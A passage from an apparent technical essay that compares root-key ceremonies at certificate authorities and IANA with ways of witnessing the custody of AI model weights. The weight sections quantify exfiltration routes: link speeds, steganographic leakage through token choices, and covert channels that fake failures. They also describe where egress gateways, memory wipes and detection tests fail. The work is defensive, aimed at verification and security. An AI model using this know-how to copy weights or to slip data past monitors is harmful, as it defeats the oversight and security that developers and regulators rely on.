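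Thayer also considered asking CAs for their ceremony reports. WebTrust had a model report suitable for publication, but Matthias Wiedenhorst, an auditor under the ETSI scheme, said that almost all the ceremony reports he had inspected or co-signed contained detailed internal information and "would never ever qualify for publication". Thayer dropped the idea for the time being. This may help explain why the ceremony reports CAs now publish contain so little. CAs may be unwilling to release a report detailed enough to be really useful to an outsider.

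The next debate was mostly about when a CA's duty ends. In *Policy 2.7.1*, Wilson (2020) proposed for Mozilla that audits continue annually from the generation of a key until Mozilla stopped trusting its certificate, or until a Qualified Auditor reported that the CA had destroyed every copy of the key. Sleevi explained that some CAs had stopped their audits because they no longer issued website certificates from a root, although browsers still trusted it. Others had asked Mozilla to remove a root and expected to be free of the rules the next day.

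Tim Hollebeek doubted that destroying a key should end the audits. A root's subordinate CAs can continue to issue certificates after its key is gone. The CA might also have subordinates it never disclosed, and a CA shutting down an old root may be doing so because its history is doubtful.

Jakob Bohm thought that only the audits of the root itself should end. He imagined a CA that, in one ceremony, creates a root, signs certificates for five subordinates, signs in advance all the revocation statements it might later need, and destroys the root key. The custody chain for that key would last one day. But the CA would have to keep the unpublished statements in audited storage, and it could never sign anything else with that key. Bohm thought this could put the CA in an impossible position if a browser maker's new rule required another signature. Still, his example shows that a CA can partly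 choose how long a custody chain lasts.

In March 2021 a participant asked about keys that CAs generate and then leave unassigned, perhaps for years. Wilson replied that he meant to cover them. A CA might generate thousands of keys at once and later use only a few, and he wanted "an audited chain of custody" for all of them. An auditor would review the ceremony documents, then check the list of keys and the HSMs' storage and access records every year. Finally, the CA would attest that it had destroyed the keys.

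The revised policy took effect on 1 May 2021, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive*. The last draft in the discussion still let a CA end its audits by destroying the key. Under the current policy, audits continue until Mozilla no longer trusts the key, even if the CA destroys it, so Hollebeek's view has prevailed.

### What version 3.1 asks of a new root

Since 1 July 2026, version 3.1 of Mozilla's policy has required a CA that wants a new root accepted to supply an auditor-witnessed ceremony report, which Thayer decided not to ask for in 2018. On a plain reading, "auditor-witnessed" is stricter than section 6.1.1.1. A CA would be wise to establish before applying whether an auditor who only watched the video counts.

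The key must also be no more than five years old when the CA applies. *Proposed Updates to MRSP to Address Root CA Life Cycles* (Wilson, 2022) had suggested three years. *MRSP 3.1* (Wilson, 2026) justified the limit mainly as a way to keep up with modern cryptographic practice and rely less on keys that had lain dormant for a long time. A key with a complete chain of custody is almost as well documented after eight years as after two, but the limit helps a little by reducing the number of years in which something could have gone wrong before Mozilla examined the records.

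Mozilla also stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old, counting from the generation date in the ceremony report. A CA that leaves a key unused for five years and then waits a year for Mozilla to accept the root gets about nine years of use from it. For a root created before July 2012 that has no ceremony report, Mozilla counts from the start date in the certificate, although the key may be older.

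Version 3.1 also clarifies what "continuous" audit coverage means. Some people had read the old wording as requiring a new audit report immediately after the ceremony. Under the new wording, there must be no gaps between audit periods, but the reports can appear on the CA's normal schedule.

Suppose a CA whose audit year runs from October to September generates a root key in March 2027 and applies to Mozilla in April. The audit report covering those months isn't due until the end of December, three months after the audit year ends. Mozilla can start considering the application with the ceremony report and the previous year's audit. This is a reasonable compromise, since the alternative would be an extra audit after every ceremony. But for up to nine months after the ceremony, Mozilla has no audit report on the key's custody, only a promise that an auditor will examine it.

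### Detailed Controls Reports

An outsider still can't tell from an unbroken series of favourable opinions how closely the auditors looked. The public report could be nearly identical whether an auditor opened the safe and compared seal numbers or only read the CA's description of the safe.

Mozilla will require each CA with a root it trusts for websites to obtain a Detailed Controls Report for every annual audit period that starts on or after 1 July 2027, so the first required reports will cover periods ending in mid-2028. The auditor has to describe the CA's systems and controls, how and when it tested them, what evidence it used, what it found and what it left out. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* justifies the new report on the grounds that traditional audit reports give only limited visibility into these things. Mozilla also hopes that the CA's own managers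 will read the report and notice weaknesses earlier.

The public won't see these reports. The CA must be able to give the latest one to Mozilla within 30 days of a request and may redact details that would endanger its security. Mozilla generally expects to read them only when it has a reason, such as an incident or an application for a new root.

Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt worried that the requirement "may substantially increase audit costs to CAs". He also thought it went against the direction of the CCADB's self-assessments, which had seemed to reduce reliance on outside auditors. But he thought the industry would benefit from more transparent and detailed audits.

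Neither Gable nor Wilson put a figure on the cost, but it could be large. WebTrust's auditors were preparing a similar report in 2020, and according to Ward and Sheehy the template for the section on tests alone was about 180 pages long. Gable's employer gives its certificates away, so it can't pass the cost on to customers. But if an auditor has tested the controls properly, much of the extra work should be writing up what it did. If the requirement makes an auditor do tests it would otherwise have skipped, both the cost and the benefit are higher. The report seems worth having for root keys in particular, because nobody can redo a poor audit once that year's records are gone.

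### The DNS root key

The domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses, also has a root key. Software uses it to check that DNS answers are genuine. IANA, the organisation that manages the key, shows the public far more than CAs do.

IANA usually holds four ceremonies a year, and at each one the root key signs the working keys for a three-month period. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) documents the ceremony held in Culpeper, Virginia, on 30 April 2026. It includes the proposed and annotated scripts, footage from three cameras, logs from the HSM and the signing computer, and the computer's operating system with its hash. Anyone could watch the ceremony live.

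Most of the time, however, the equipment is in a safe. IANA has been alternating between Culpeper and El Segundo, California, so each site's equipment goes about six months between ceremonies. To connect one ceremony to the next, the participants check each HSM's serial number and the number on its sealed bag against the earlier record. They use a sealed bag because opening it should leave a mark, even though copying a key leaves none on the key itself.

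The cards that activate the HSM are in a different safe. Kolkman (2016), in *27th DNS Root Key Ceremony*, described the arrangement at Culpeper, where he was one of seven outside key-holders. Each card is in its own deposit box inside the safe, and a quorum of key-holders has to help open the boxes. Different groups of people control the outer doors, the cage and the safes. IANA also maintains the safes separately. On the day before the April 2026 ceremony, it held a session for each safe, with its own script and two cameras.

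The key-holders are also witnesses, and they can publish what they saw without going through IANA. Kolkman did so after the October 2016 ceremony, which generated a new root key. He published the key's hash and reported one departure from the script, made because some USB sticks were unformatted. He also took one of the two old start-up discs that IANA was discarding and computed its hash on his own machine. The result matched the hash recorded two ceremonies earlier, so an outsider had checked one step in the chain of custody for himself. He noted, however, that he had tested only one disc and had not reviewed the software on it.

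IANA also has annual audits of the root key. IANA (2026) reported the sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions, for the period ending on 30 November 2025. The series therefore goes back to about 2010, when IANA generated the first root key.

CAs could copy some of this without much extra work. IANA has to sign with the DNS root key every quarter, so it opens its safes anyway, whereas a CA may have no other reason to open its own more than once or twice a year. But a CA could check the seals once a year with its auditor present and publish the bag numbers. Outside key-holders would be harder to arrange, since several of them would have to travel whenever the CA wanted to use the key.

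### Old hardware and a new key in 2026

At the April ceremony, IANA retired two HSMs, 5E and 6E, and published a certificate for the destruction of each one's critical components. The certificates' file names include the date 1 May, the day after the ceremony, so a complete custody record would also cover who had the components overnight. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the destruction of two more HSMs, 5W and 6W, on the agenda for 12 August.

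IANA was also replacing the root key itself. It generated the new key, KSK-2024, in April 2024, imported it into more HSMs that July, and introduced it into the DNS in January 2025. Its log titles from April 2026 suggest that it had prepared signatures for going back to the old key if the change failed.

The new key took over on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. Four days later ICANN, the organisation responsible for IANA, announced that the change had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected. A month before the change, Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, had predicted that most people would never notice it, except possibly where AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration.

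The old key is the one whose hash Kolkman published in 2016. ICANN plans to revoke it on 11 January 2027, and IANA is scheduled to delete it on 29 April and generate another new key the next day. Once software stops trusting the old key, nobody can use an undiscovered copy to forge DNS records that the software will accept. Replacing a key therefore limits the harm from a break in its custody chain, even if nobody ever discovers the break.

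## Why model weights are harder to witness than a key

Replacing a key makes old copies of it almost worthless, but an AI developer can't devalue a stolen copy of a model's weights this way. Whoever has the copy can run the model for as long as suitable hardware exists, whatever the developer does afterwards. Weights also differ from keys in several ways that matter to a witness:

| | Root key | Weights of a large model |
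|---|---|---|
| Size | 48 bytes on the P-384 curve | About 2 TB for a trillion parameters |
| Creation | In a moment, inside one HSM | Over weeks or months, across thousands of chips |
| Readable form | Stays inside the HSM | In the chips' memory and in checkpoints |
| Copies in normal work | A few encrypted backups | Frequent checkpoints, then a copy for each group of servers |
| Normal use | Rare, with the key offline in between | Constant, on machines that answer customers |
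| After a theft | Browsers can stop trusting the root | Nobody can recall the copy |

### One device for a day, or thousands for months

At a key ceremony, the auditor can concentrate on one device, built to keep the key inside. Training instead runs on many accelerators, chips specialised for AI arithmetic, and each one holds part of the weights in readable form because it has to calculate with them. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 accelerators. Watching that many for 90 days would take about 1.5 million device-days, compared with one or two for a root key.

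The closest equivalent to an HSM for training is confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts and isolates the data it is working on. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on AI verification, current versions typically don't suit training or running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. These versions also offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the hardware.

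The weights remain exposed after training. A CA can keep its root key in a safe for most of the year, but a company has to run its model to earn money from it. If each working copy occupies 16 accelerators, a company that serves the model from 200,000 accelerators has 12,500 complete copies in memory at once.

Theft of weights is also harder to remedy. Browsers could block eMudhra's weak certificates, but software that runs a model doesn't check a list of trusted weights, and a thief could ignore such a list anyway.

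A CA shows that its root key could have left through only a few routes and that each route had controls. This doesn't prove that no other copy exists, because root keys have backups and a witness can't rule out one more. An AI developer could try to show the same for its model weights, but it would have to control far more routes for much longer.

One difference, size, favours the developer. The weights in the table are about 42 billion times the size of a P-384 key. The key fits on an index card, while 2 TB needs a disk or a fast connection, and a guard or a network monitor has some chance of noticing either.

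### The arithmetic of checkpoints

The 2 TB figure assumes a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, at two bytes each. Both assumptions are realistic. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K2 at roughly a trillion parameters. They calculate that one copy of Llama 3.1's weights takes up 810 GB, which is two bytes per parameter.

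A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger because it also includes the optimiser's state. A common arrangement stores a two-byte working value for each parameter, a more precise four-byte version, and two running averages of four bytes each. That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for a trillion parameters. This figure is illustrative, since developers who store the averages less precisely need less space.

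A developer that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days writes 24 × 90 = 2,160 of them, or about 30,000 TB. Hourly saving is also an assumption, but a sensible one for a large cluster. Meta's run was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to figures quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). With interruptions that frequent, a developer that saved daily would hardly make progress, while one that saves hourly loses half an hour of work on average each time.

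A ninety-day training run is also plausible. Training Llama 3.1 required about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 16,384 accelerators 67 days if each did 400 trillion useful operations a second.

The developer will probably delete most of these checkpoints as it goes. But each was a complete, readable copy of the model while it existed, and a witness who arrives later has to trust the developer's account of the deletions.

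A thief needs only one checkpoint, and can leave out the optimiser's state. A 100-gigabit link, typical at the edge of a data centre, carries 2 TB of weights in 160 seconds. Rounding each parameter to four bits would cut this to 40 seconds, though it would usually make the model somewhat worse.

### Copies made before the witness arrives

Suppose an auditor arrives on day 90, watches the developer compute a hash of the final weights, and publishes it. The hash commits the developer to the exact file it had that day without revealing the contents, but it can't show whether somebody took a copy on day 85, when 94% of the training was done. SwissSign's auditor also arrived late and had the same problem, but SwissSign's key had been kept in a bank safe in the meantime, and the weights have not.

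For model weights, the equivalent of the moment before a key exists is the start of training, when the developer normally fills the model with random numbers. Anyone could produce numbers like these, so a copy of them is worthless. If observation starts then, nobody else has a valuable copy at the outset, and the evidence has to show that this remains true through every hour of training. If the developer starts from an older model instead, the evidence also has to cover that model's training.

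### Recording the run from the first step

The simplest way to start early is to commit to every checkpoint as the run produces it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes this in an example rule for an agreement between rival states. Developers would give at least one independent body commitments to all checkpoints and to the training data used between them. With 32-byte hashes, the commitments for 2,160 checkpoints take up about 69 kilobytes, so storage is not an obstacle. The body could later confirm that a given file came from the declared run, and from which hour, but it could not tell whether anyone had copied the file.

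A third party could also run the training itself. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small platform built to do this. The developer submits a dataset, a model and settings, but can't log in to the machines or run its own code on them. The platform trains the model in a fixed container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record that anyone can check with the platform's public key. In tests, it reliably detected altered files, and making the record added negligible time.

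This is close to having an auditor in the room throughout, but the platform handles only pre-approved TensorFlow jobs, such as sorting images into categories. No frontier developer could work under those restrictions today. When training ends, the developer downloads the model, and the platform has no record of what happens to that copy.

A third option is to have the chips keep the log. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a secure processor that sits beside an accelerator and saves snapshots of its memory, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could probably be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. An inspector could compare the snapshots, or hashes of them, with the weights the developer declared.

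The log is only as reliable as the chip that makes it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that on-chip methods need secure boot, which controls the software a chip starts with, and that nobody should be able to disable it without leaving a trace. The chip should also have a private key for signing its messages. With 16,384 accelerators, there could be 16,384 of these keys, each of which would have to be kept secure.

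*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware mechanisms by readiness. On-chip metering of computation and cryptographic proof of training are among the least mature. Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to be in enough chips.

Even a perfect chip log would show only which weights were in memory at a given time. If somebody with access to the machine copied them, the log would look the same.

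### Transcripts that others can check

Commitments alone don't show that the developer trained the model as it claims, since it could hash a series of invented files. A training transcript addresses this by recording enough about each step for someone to repeat a sample of the steps and compare the results.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes the most practical system so far. The system adds a record to a signed chain each time the weights are updated. The record contains fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, the optimiser's state, and the batch of data. Each record depends on the one before it, so nobody can later replace one in the middle unnoticed.

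Hashing all the weights at every update would be slow, so the system multiplies each matrix of weights *θ* by a fixed, narrower matrix *Q* and hashes the smaller product *θQ*. For example, if the weights are 3 and 5 and *Q* = (0.6, 0.8), the product is 3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.8. Changing only one weight always changes the product, so a cheat who wants to keep it at 5.8 has to change both, for instance to 7 and 2. Liu and Sharma prove that, more generally, a change that leaves the product the same has to alter many weights, which makes it easier to catch in other ways.

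The system also repeats a random sample of the updates, 1% of them in the main tests. If no other check could catch a false update, a trainer who falsified *k* updates would escape detection with probability 0.99*ᵏ*, which is 99% for one false update and about 5% for 300.

Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, splitting the largest across two accelerators. Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system was nearly certain to catch data added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. They also tried to change the 100-million-parameter model's behaviour while keeping the fingerprint the same, and the system detected every meaningful change.

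These are good results, but a trillion-parameter model is about 500 times as large as the largest one tested. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's machines and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour or alter it unnoticed, which they call an engineering assumption. That assumption is much harder to rely on when a well-funded developer has months to study the program.

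*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower case, in which a cloud company fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on a customer's data. The paper's system, AFTUNE, divides the fine-tuning into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers and a few training steps. The company stores the values at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer later picks blocks at random, and a secure enclave (an isolated part of a processor) recomputes them.

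If the company has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten, each check has a 90% chance of missing the tampering. The chance that all ten miss it is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the customer catches the company about 65% of the time. Training took 11% to 28% longer for a 14-billion-parameter model, depending on block size, and 18% to 36% longer for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Zero-knowledge proofs would reduce the need to trust hardware. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that proving a whole training run this way would multiply its cost by about 500,000. They propose proving only randomly chosen steps and linking those steps to hashes that the trainer publishes during the run and to an auditor's record of the traffic between machines.

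Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run, excluding the cost of making the proofs. Most of the estimated cost comes from forcing the accelerators to produce exactly the same result each time, which took 1.6% to 8.2% longer on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight accelerators. The complete system doesn't exist yet, so nobody has measured it. The researchers expect a proof of concept within about three years and list thirteen open problems. The first version wouldn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter example, is one of these.

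*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a more limited proof, which shows that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. The computation it requires doesn't grow with the number of training steps, but it doesn't show how the developer arrived at those weights.

### Why a correct transcript can't rule out a copy

Suppose two training runs use the same starting weights, data and sequence of calculations, but during the second an engineer copies the checkpoint from hour 2,000 to a portable disk and takes it home. Copying a file doesn't change the calculation, so both runs produce the same weights at every step and their transcripts record the same computation. A verifier who has only the transcript and accepts the honest run must therefore also accept the run with the theft.

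A proof of training, however good, doesn't show that nobody has copied the weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a demonstration that somebody trained a model according to a public algorithm. An engineer who had copied the weights to a disk could truthfully give the same demonstration. In the *Training Witnesses* threat model, the trainer has full user-level control of the machine's memory and storage, so it can copy anything in them without breaking any of the system's guarantees.

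Transcripts can make custody harder, because someone has to store the material needed to repeat the training steps. AFTUNE stored 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples with the 14-billion-parameter model, at least six times the size of the model's weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the trainer keep the weights from each of the last 100 steps. For Llama 3.1, that is 81 TB, or another 100 full sets of weights to guard. A developer that cares mainly about custody might reasonably choose a less thorough transcript.

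A transcript is still useful for custody when combined with other evidence. It establishes what the machines were supposed to be doing, and therefore what data they needed to send. An auditor who also has a record of everything that left the building can compare the two.

### Limits on outgoing data

Egress limits restrict how much data can leave a system, and in what form. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) recommend these limits and report that Anthropic uses them. They also suggest a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which every message that leaves a server must be a response to one that came in.

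The size of the weights makes such limits effective, particularly during training, when a cluster may have little to send out except logs. At one megabit per second, sending 2 TB would take 185 days, about twice the length of the run. A copy compressed to four bits per parameter would take 46 days, so a thief who finished on day 90 would have a model from day 44. The limits work less well if the run spans several data centres, which have to exchange large amounts of data constantly. The developer also has to send the finished weights out once, to the servers that will run them, and a witness should watch that transfer.

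Limits on outgoing data are harder to apply once the model has customers, because its answers have to leave the servers. A model usually has several acceptable choices for the next token (a word or part of a word), and an attacker who controls the servers can hide data in these choices, a technique called steganography. A verifier can repeat the calculation and check that the answer matches, but small rounding differences between runs still leave room to hide some data.

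Cankaya and colleagues estimate this room at about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 accelerators each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the total is 200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second. At this rate, the 2 TB in this example would leak in under five days. This is a worst case, in which every accelerator is fully busy and the attacker controls every answer. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would remove most of this room, and they cite recent work suggesting that this is possible with little overhead.

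Their own design is a gateway that all of a data centre's traffic would pass through. It hashes the contents, overwrites fields that could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so their timing can't carry one. The auditor gets only the hashes and can later demand the data behind any of them. Glass fibre splitters let the developer and the auditor check each other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor the other supplied.

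Some tiny leaks would remain. An attacker could fake hardware failures and encode about 13 bits in the point where each answer breaks off. At 96 failures a day, that is around 1,250 bits. Sending 2 TB of weights this way would take 35 million years, but sending a P-384 key would take less than eight hours.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments. It presents a statistical test that a verifier can apply after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. Within 250 answers, the test failed to detect some attacks that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token. Rates that low might slow the theft of weights enough to matter, but they don't protect small secrets, such as the wrapping key a developer might use to encrypt its weights.

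Nobody has yet tested the gateway in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre may carry 100,000. The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway, so guards and searches are needed to stop someone from carrying out a disk in a bag. Cankaya's working paper calls for continuous monitoring of who enters and leaves the data centre and which devices they touch. CAs already do something similar at their ceremonies, but only for a few hours in one room.

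### Proofs of erasure

At the end of the run, the developer could wipe the training machines so that only a few declared copies of the weights remain. A witness could check the wipe with a proof of secure erasure. The witness has the machine fill all its memory with specified data that can't be compressed, then requests the contents of random locations. If the machine has stored all of the data, it has no room for anything else. Searching for leftover files wouldn't be enough, because the machine could hide them.

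The machine might discard some of the data and recalculate it on demand. To prevent this, the data comes from a long chain of hashes, in which each value depends on earlier ones, and the machine has to answer within a time limit. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes tests of such a method by the engineering firm Amodo Design. The method was set up so that recovering a missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes, but the processor could compute only about 40,900 within the one-millisecond limit.

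The firm ran its tests on a machine with H200 accelerators and scaled up the results to a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. Wiping the tray's working memory would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its 15 TB of disk space as well could take more than 24 hours, because disks slow down during long writes. One drive in the tests was advertised at 4,000 MB per second but averaged about 160.

Leaving 16,384 accelerators idle for 24 hours is affordable. At an assumed $2 an hour for each accelerator, it costs about $800,000, which is less than 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

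The memory that a machine can't wipe, because its operating system and drivers need it, is a bigger problem. The firm expects to get this below 1 GiB. That is negligible for one machine, but a cluster with four accelerators per tray has 4,096 trays, and 1 GiB on each adds up to about 4.4 TB, enough to hold two complete copies of the weights. A verifier would need some other check on that memory, such as comparing it with a known copy of the operating system.

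The developer must also wipe all its storage at the same time, or it could keep a copy by moving it from disk to disk. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) notes that memory-erasure protocols commonly assume the device gets no outside help during the test. In a cluster built for fast communication, someone has to enforce this, either by disconnecting the machines or by timing answers precisely enough to detect help from a neighbouring machine. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

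More frequent wipes would leave less time for copying. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping memory every few minutes, which would erase new checkpoints before anyone could finish uploading them. But the proposal is meant to stop training. An honest developer needs its checkpoints to survive interruptions, so one wipe at the end is more realistic.

That wipe covers only the machines the verifier knows about and, as with crushing an HSM, any copies that left earlier survive. If the outgoing connections were open for 90 days, a perfect wipe on day 91 adds little. If the developer limited those connections from the first day and guards checked what people carried out, most of the remaining copies should be inside the building, where a wipe can reach them.

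## Drawing up a custody record at the end of a training run

Once a developer has wiped its training machines, an auditor could draw up a custody record for the remaining copies of the model. The record would contain a commitment to the model (its hash), a list of the known copies, the rules for using them, and the auditor's findings. Nobody seems to have published a procedure for this, but most of the parts exist. Software companies sign models, cloud services encrypt weights, and CAs generate keys in front of auditors. The proposal to combine these parts in front of an auditor is an inference from what CAs do.

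| Step | What the witness can check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Define which files make up the model | The list matches what the servers load | Existing model-signing tools |
| Freeze the files in a fixed format | The storage no longer accepts changes | Inferred |
| Compute a commitment | A second computer gets the same hash | Existing tools |
| List every known copy and checkpoint | Storage logs and spot visits agree with the list | Inferred from CAs' records of backups |
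| Delete or register each one | The wipe, or the entry in the list | Small-scale tests of wiping; the register is inferred |
| Generate a wrapping key in an HSM under a quorum | The same things as at a CA's ceremony | CA practice |
| Encrypt the copies the developer keeps | A test decryption gives the recorded hash | Encryption is common; the witnessed test is inferred |
| Publish a report that states its exclusions | The report matches the signed script | CA practice; the wording is inferred |

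The best time to draw up a custody record is after the last training step and before the model goes into service. Once the model is in service, the developer could have thousands of readable copies to account for.

### Which files count as the model

Besides the weights, a server needs to load a configuration file, which describes the network's layers, and a tokenizer, which turns text into tokens. A chat model usually also has a template, which formats the conversation before the model processes it. The signature format of the OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, can cover all of these with one digital signature on a list of the files and their hashes.

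This is the best-established part of the procedure. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool for signing models this way. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check that a Granite model's signature belongs to an IBM address. Anyone can download these models, so the signature is meant to protect users from altered copies and does not prevent copying. A developer that keeps its weights secret can still use the same kind of list to define what the custody record covers.

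The list should include every file. Publishers often sign only some files and keep editing templates and metadata afterward, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). A thief mainly wants the weights, but a changed template can change how a model behaves. Adding the small files takes almost no effort and prevents a later argument about which model the auditor saw.

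The developer has to fix the format because a hash depends on the exact bytes. Saving the same numbers with the layers in a different order produces a different hash. The developer should choose the format its servers will load, write the files once, and make the storage read-only. The final checkpoint contains the weights as well as the optimiser's state, so the developer has to delete it or give it its own entry.

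### Hash trees

The developer could hash all 2 TB of weights as one stream, but a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, is more useful because it lets someone check part of a file without having the rest. The developer cuts the file into chunks and hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash is left. This last hash, called the root (unrelated to a CA's root key), serves as the commitment.

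Suppose a file has four chunks, A, B, C and D, with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Hashing *a* and *b* together gives *ab*, hashing *c* and *d* together gives *cd*, and hashing *ab* and *cd* gives the root. An auditor who knows the root and has chunk C needs only two more values, *d* and *ab*, to check that C belongs to the file. She hashes C to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, and combines *ab* with *cd* to get the root. If C is wrong by a single bit, her result won't match the root, and nobody can feasibly construct a false chunk that passes.

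The numbers for 2 TB are manageable:

- Chunks of 4 MB give 2 TB / 4 MB = 500,000 hashes.
- Halving 500,000 nineteen times, rounding up where necessary, leaves one. The tree therefore has 19 levels above the chunks' own hashes.
- With SHA-256, the root is 32 bytes long, however large the file is.
- The proof for one chunk contains one neighbouring hash per level, or 19 × 32 = 608 bytes.
- At 2 GB per second, one stream hashes the file in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

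That speed is realistic for an ordinary processor. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, which is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. The speed depends on the hash function, though. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report times of up to 26 seconds for a model of about 8.6 GB, and at that rate 2 TB would take an hour and 40 minutes. Either speed is fast enough for the auditor to have a second computer repeat the calculation. Each chunk is hashed independently, so several processors can share the work.

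Gan and Ghodsi's system hashes a model while it is still in an accelerator's memory, before anyone saves it to disk. This suits a ceremony because nobody can alter the file between training and hashing. In their main tests, SHA-256 hashing was 1.1 to 30 times as fast as on a CPU, but the largest model had only 1.6 billion parameters. The system also copies the private signing key into the accelerator's memory, which would be a bad idea in a ceremony. The accelerator can instead compute the hash and leave the signing to an HSM. The signing tool *model-signing 1.1.1* already supports devices that use PKCS #11, the usual software interface to HSMs.

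### When a sample of chunks is enough

If reading the whole file at a later audit is inconvenient, the auditor can check random chunks instead. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) introduced this kind of test for customers who want to know whether a storage company still has their files. If 1% of the chunks differ from the recorded ones, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding a difference. The auditor reads 300 chunks of 4 MB each, or 1.2 GB, which is less than a thousandth of the file.

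The method works badly when few chunks differ, as *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* acknowledges. If only one of the 500,000 chunks is wrong, 300 checks have a 0.06% chance of finding it, and the auditor would have to check 475,000 chunks for a 95% chance.

Even a small change to the weights can alter a model's output. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) altered the numbers that a small model uses to represent one token, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Sampling could miss such a change, so the auditor should hash the whole file at the ceremony and sample only for routine checks afterward.

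### Publishing a plain or a salted hash

If the developer publishes the plain root hash, anyone who has an exact copy of the model can hash it and confirm what it is. A journalist who receives a leaked file could do this without asking the developer, and so could someone considering buying the file from a thief.

A salted hash prevents both. The developer picks 32 random bytes (the salt), joins them to the root, and publishes the hash of the result. This still commits the developer to the same files, but only people who know the salt can check a copy. The developer and the auditor would each keep the salt, because otherwise the developer could later refuse to produce it.

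Short secrets must be salted before they are hashed, because otherwise anyone can hash likely values and look for a match. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for auditing AI scoring services that uses salted hashes for customers' prompts and the model's responses. The system also uses a published commitment to the weights, so that a provider can't quietly switch to a cheaper model. Nobody can guess 2 TB of weights, so whether to salt their hash in the custody record depends on who should be able to recognise a copy.

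A plain hash is of fairly little use to a thief once a model is on sale, because a buyer can test stolen weights by running them and comparing the answers with those of the public service. Buyers cannot make that comparison for an unreleased model, so a plain hash would be valuable proof that the stolen weights are genuine. A sensible compromise is to publish the salted hash on the day of the ceremony and reveal the salt when the model is released.

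The auditor should keep the 500,000 chunk hashes private. They take up only 16 MB, and they are useful because a thief who alters one bit changes the root but leaves the other 499,999 chunks matching. Publishing the hashes could reveal more than the developer wants. For example, if the developer started from an open model and left some layers unchanged, outsiders might find chunks that match.

### Listing the copies

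The inventory is the most laborious part, and existing tools help with it least. For each copy, the developer would record the commitment, format, location, and storage device's serial number, as well as whether the copy is encrypted and who can read it. For each deleted checkpoint, the developer would record the hash, the time of deletion, and the evidence that it was deleted.

If the developer published commitments to its checkpoints during the run, the auditor can go through the commitments and ask what happened to each checkpoint. Otherwise she has to rely on the developer's storage logs.

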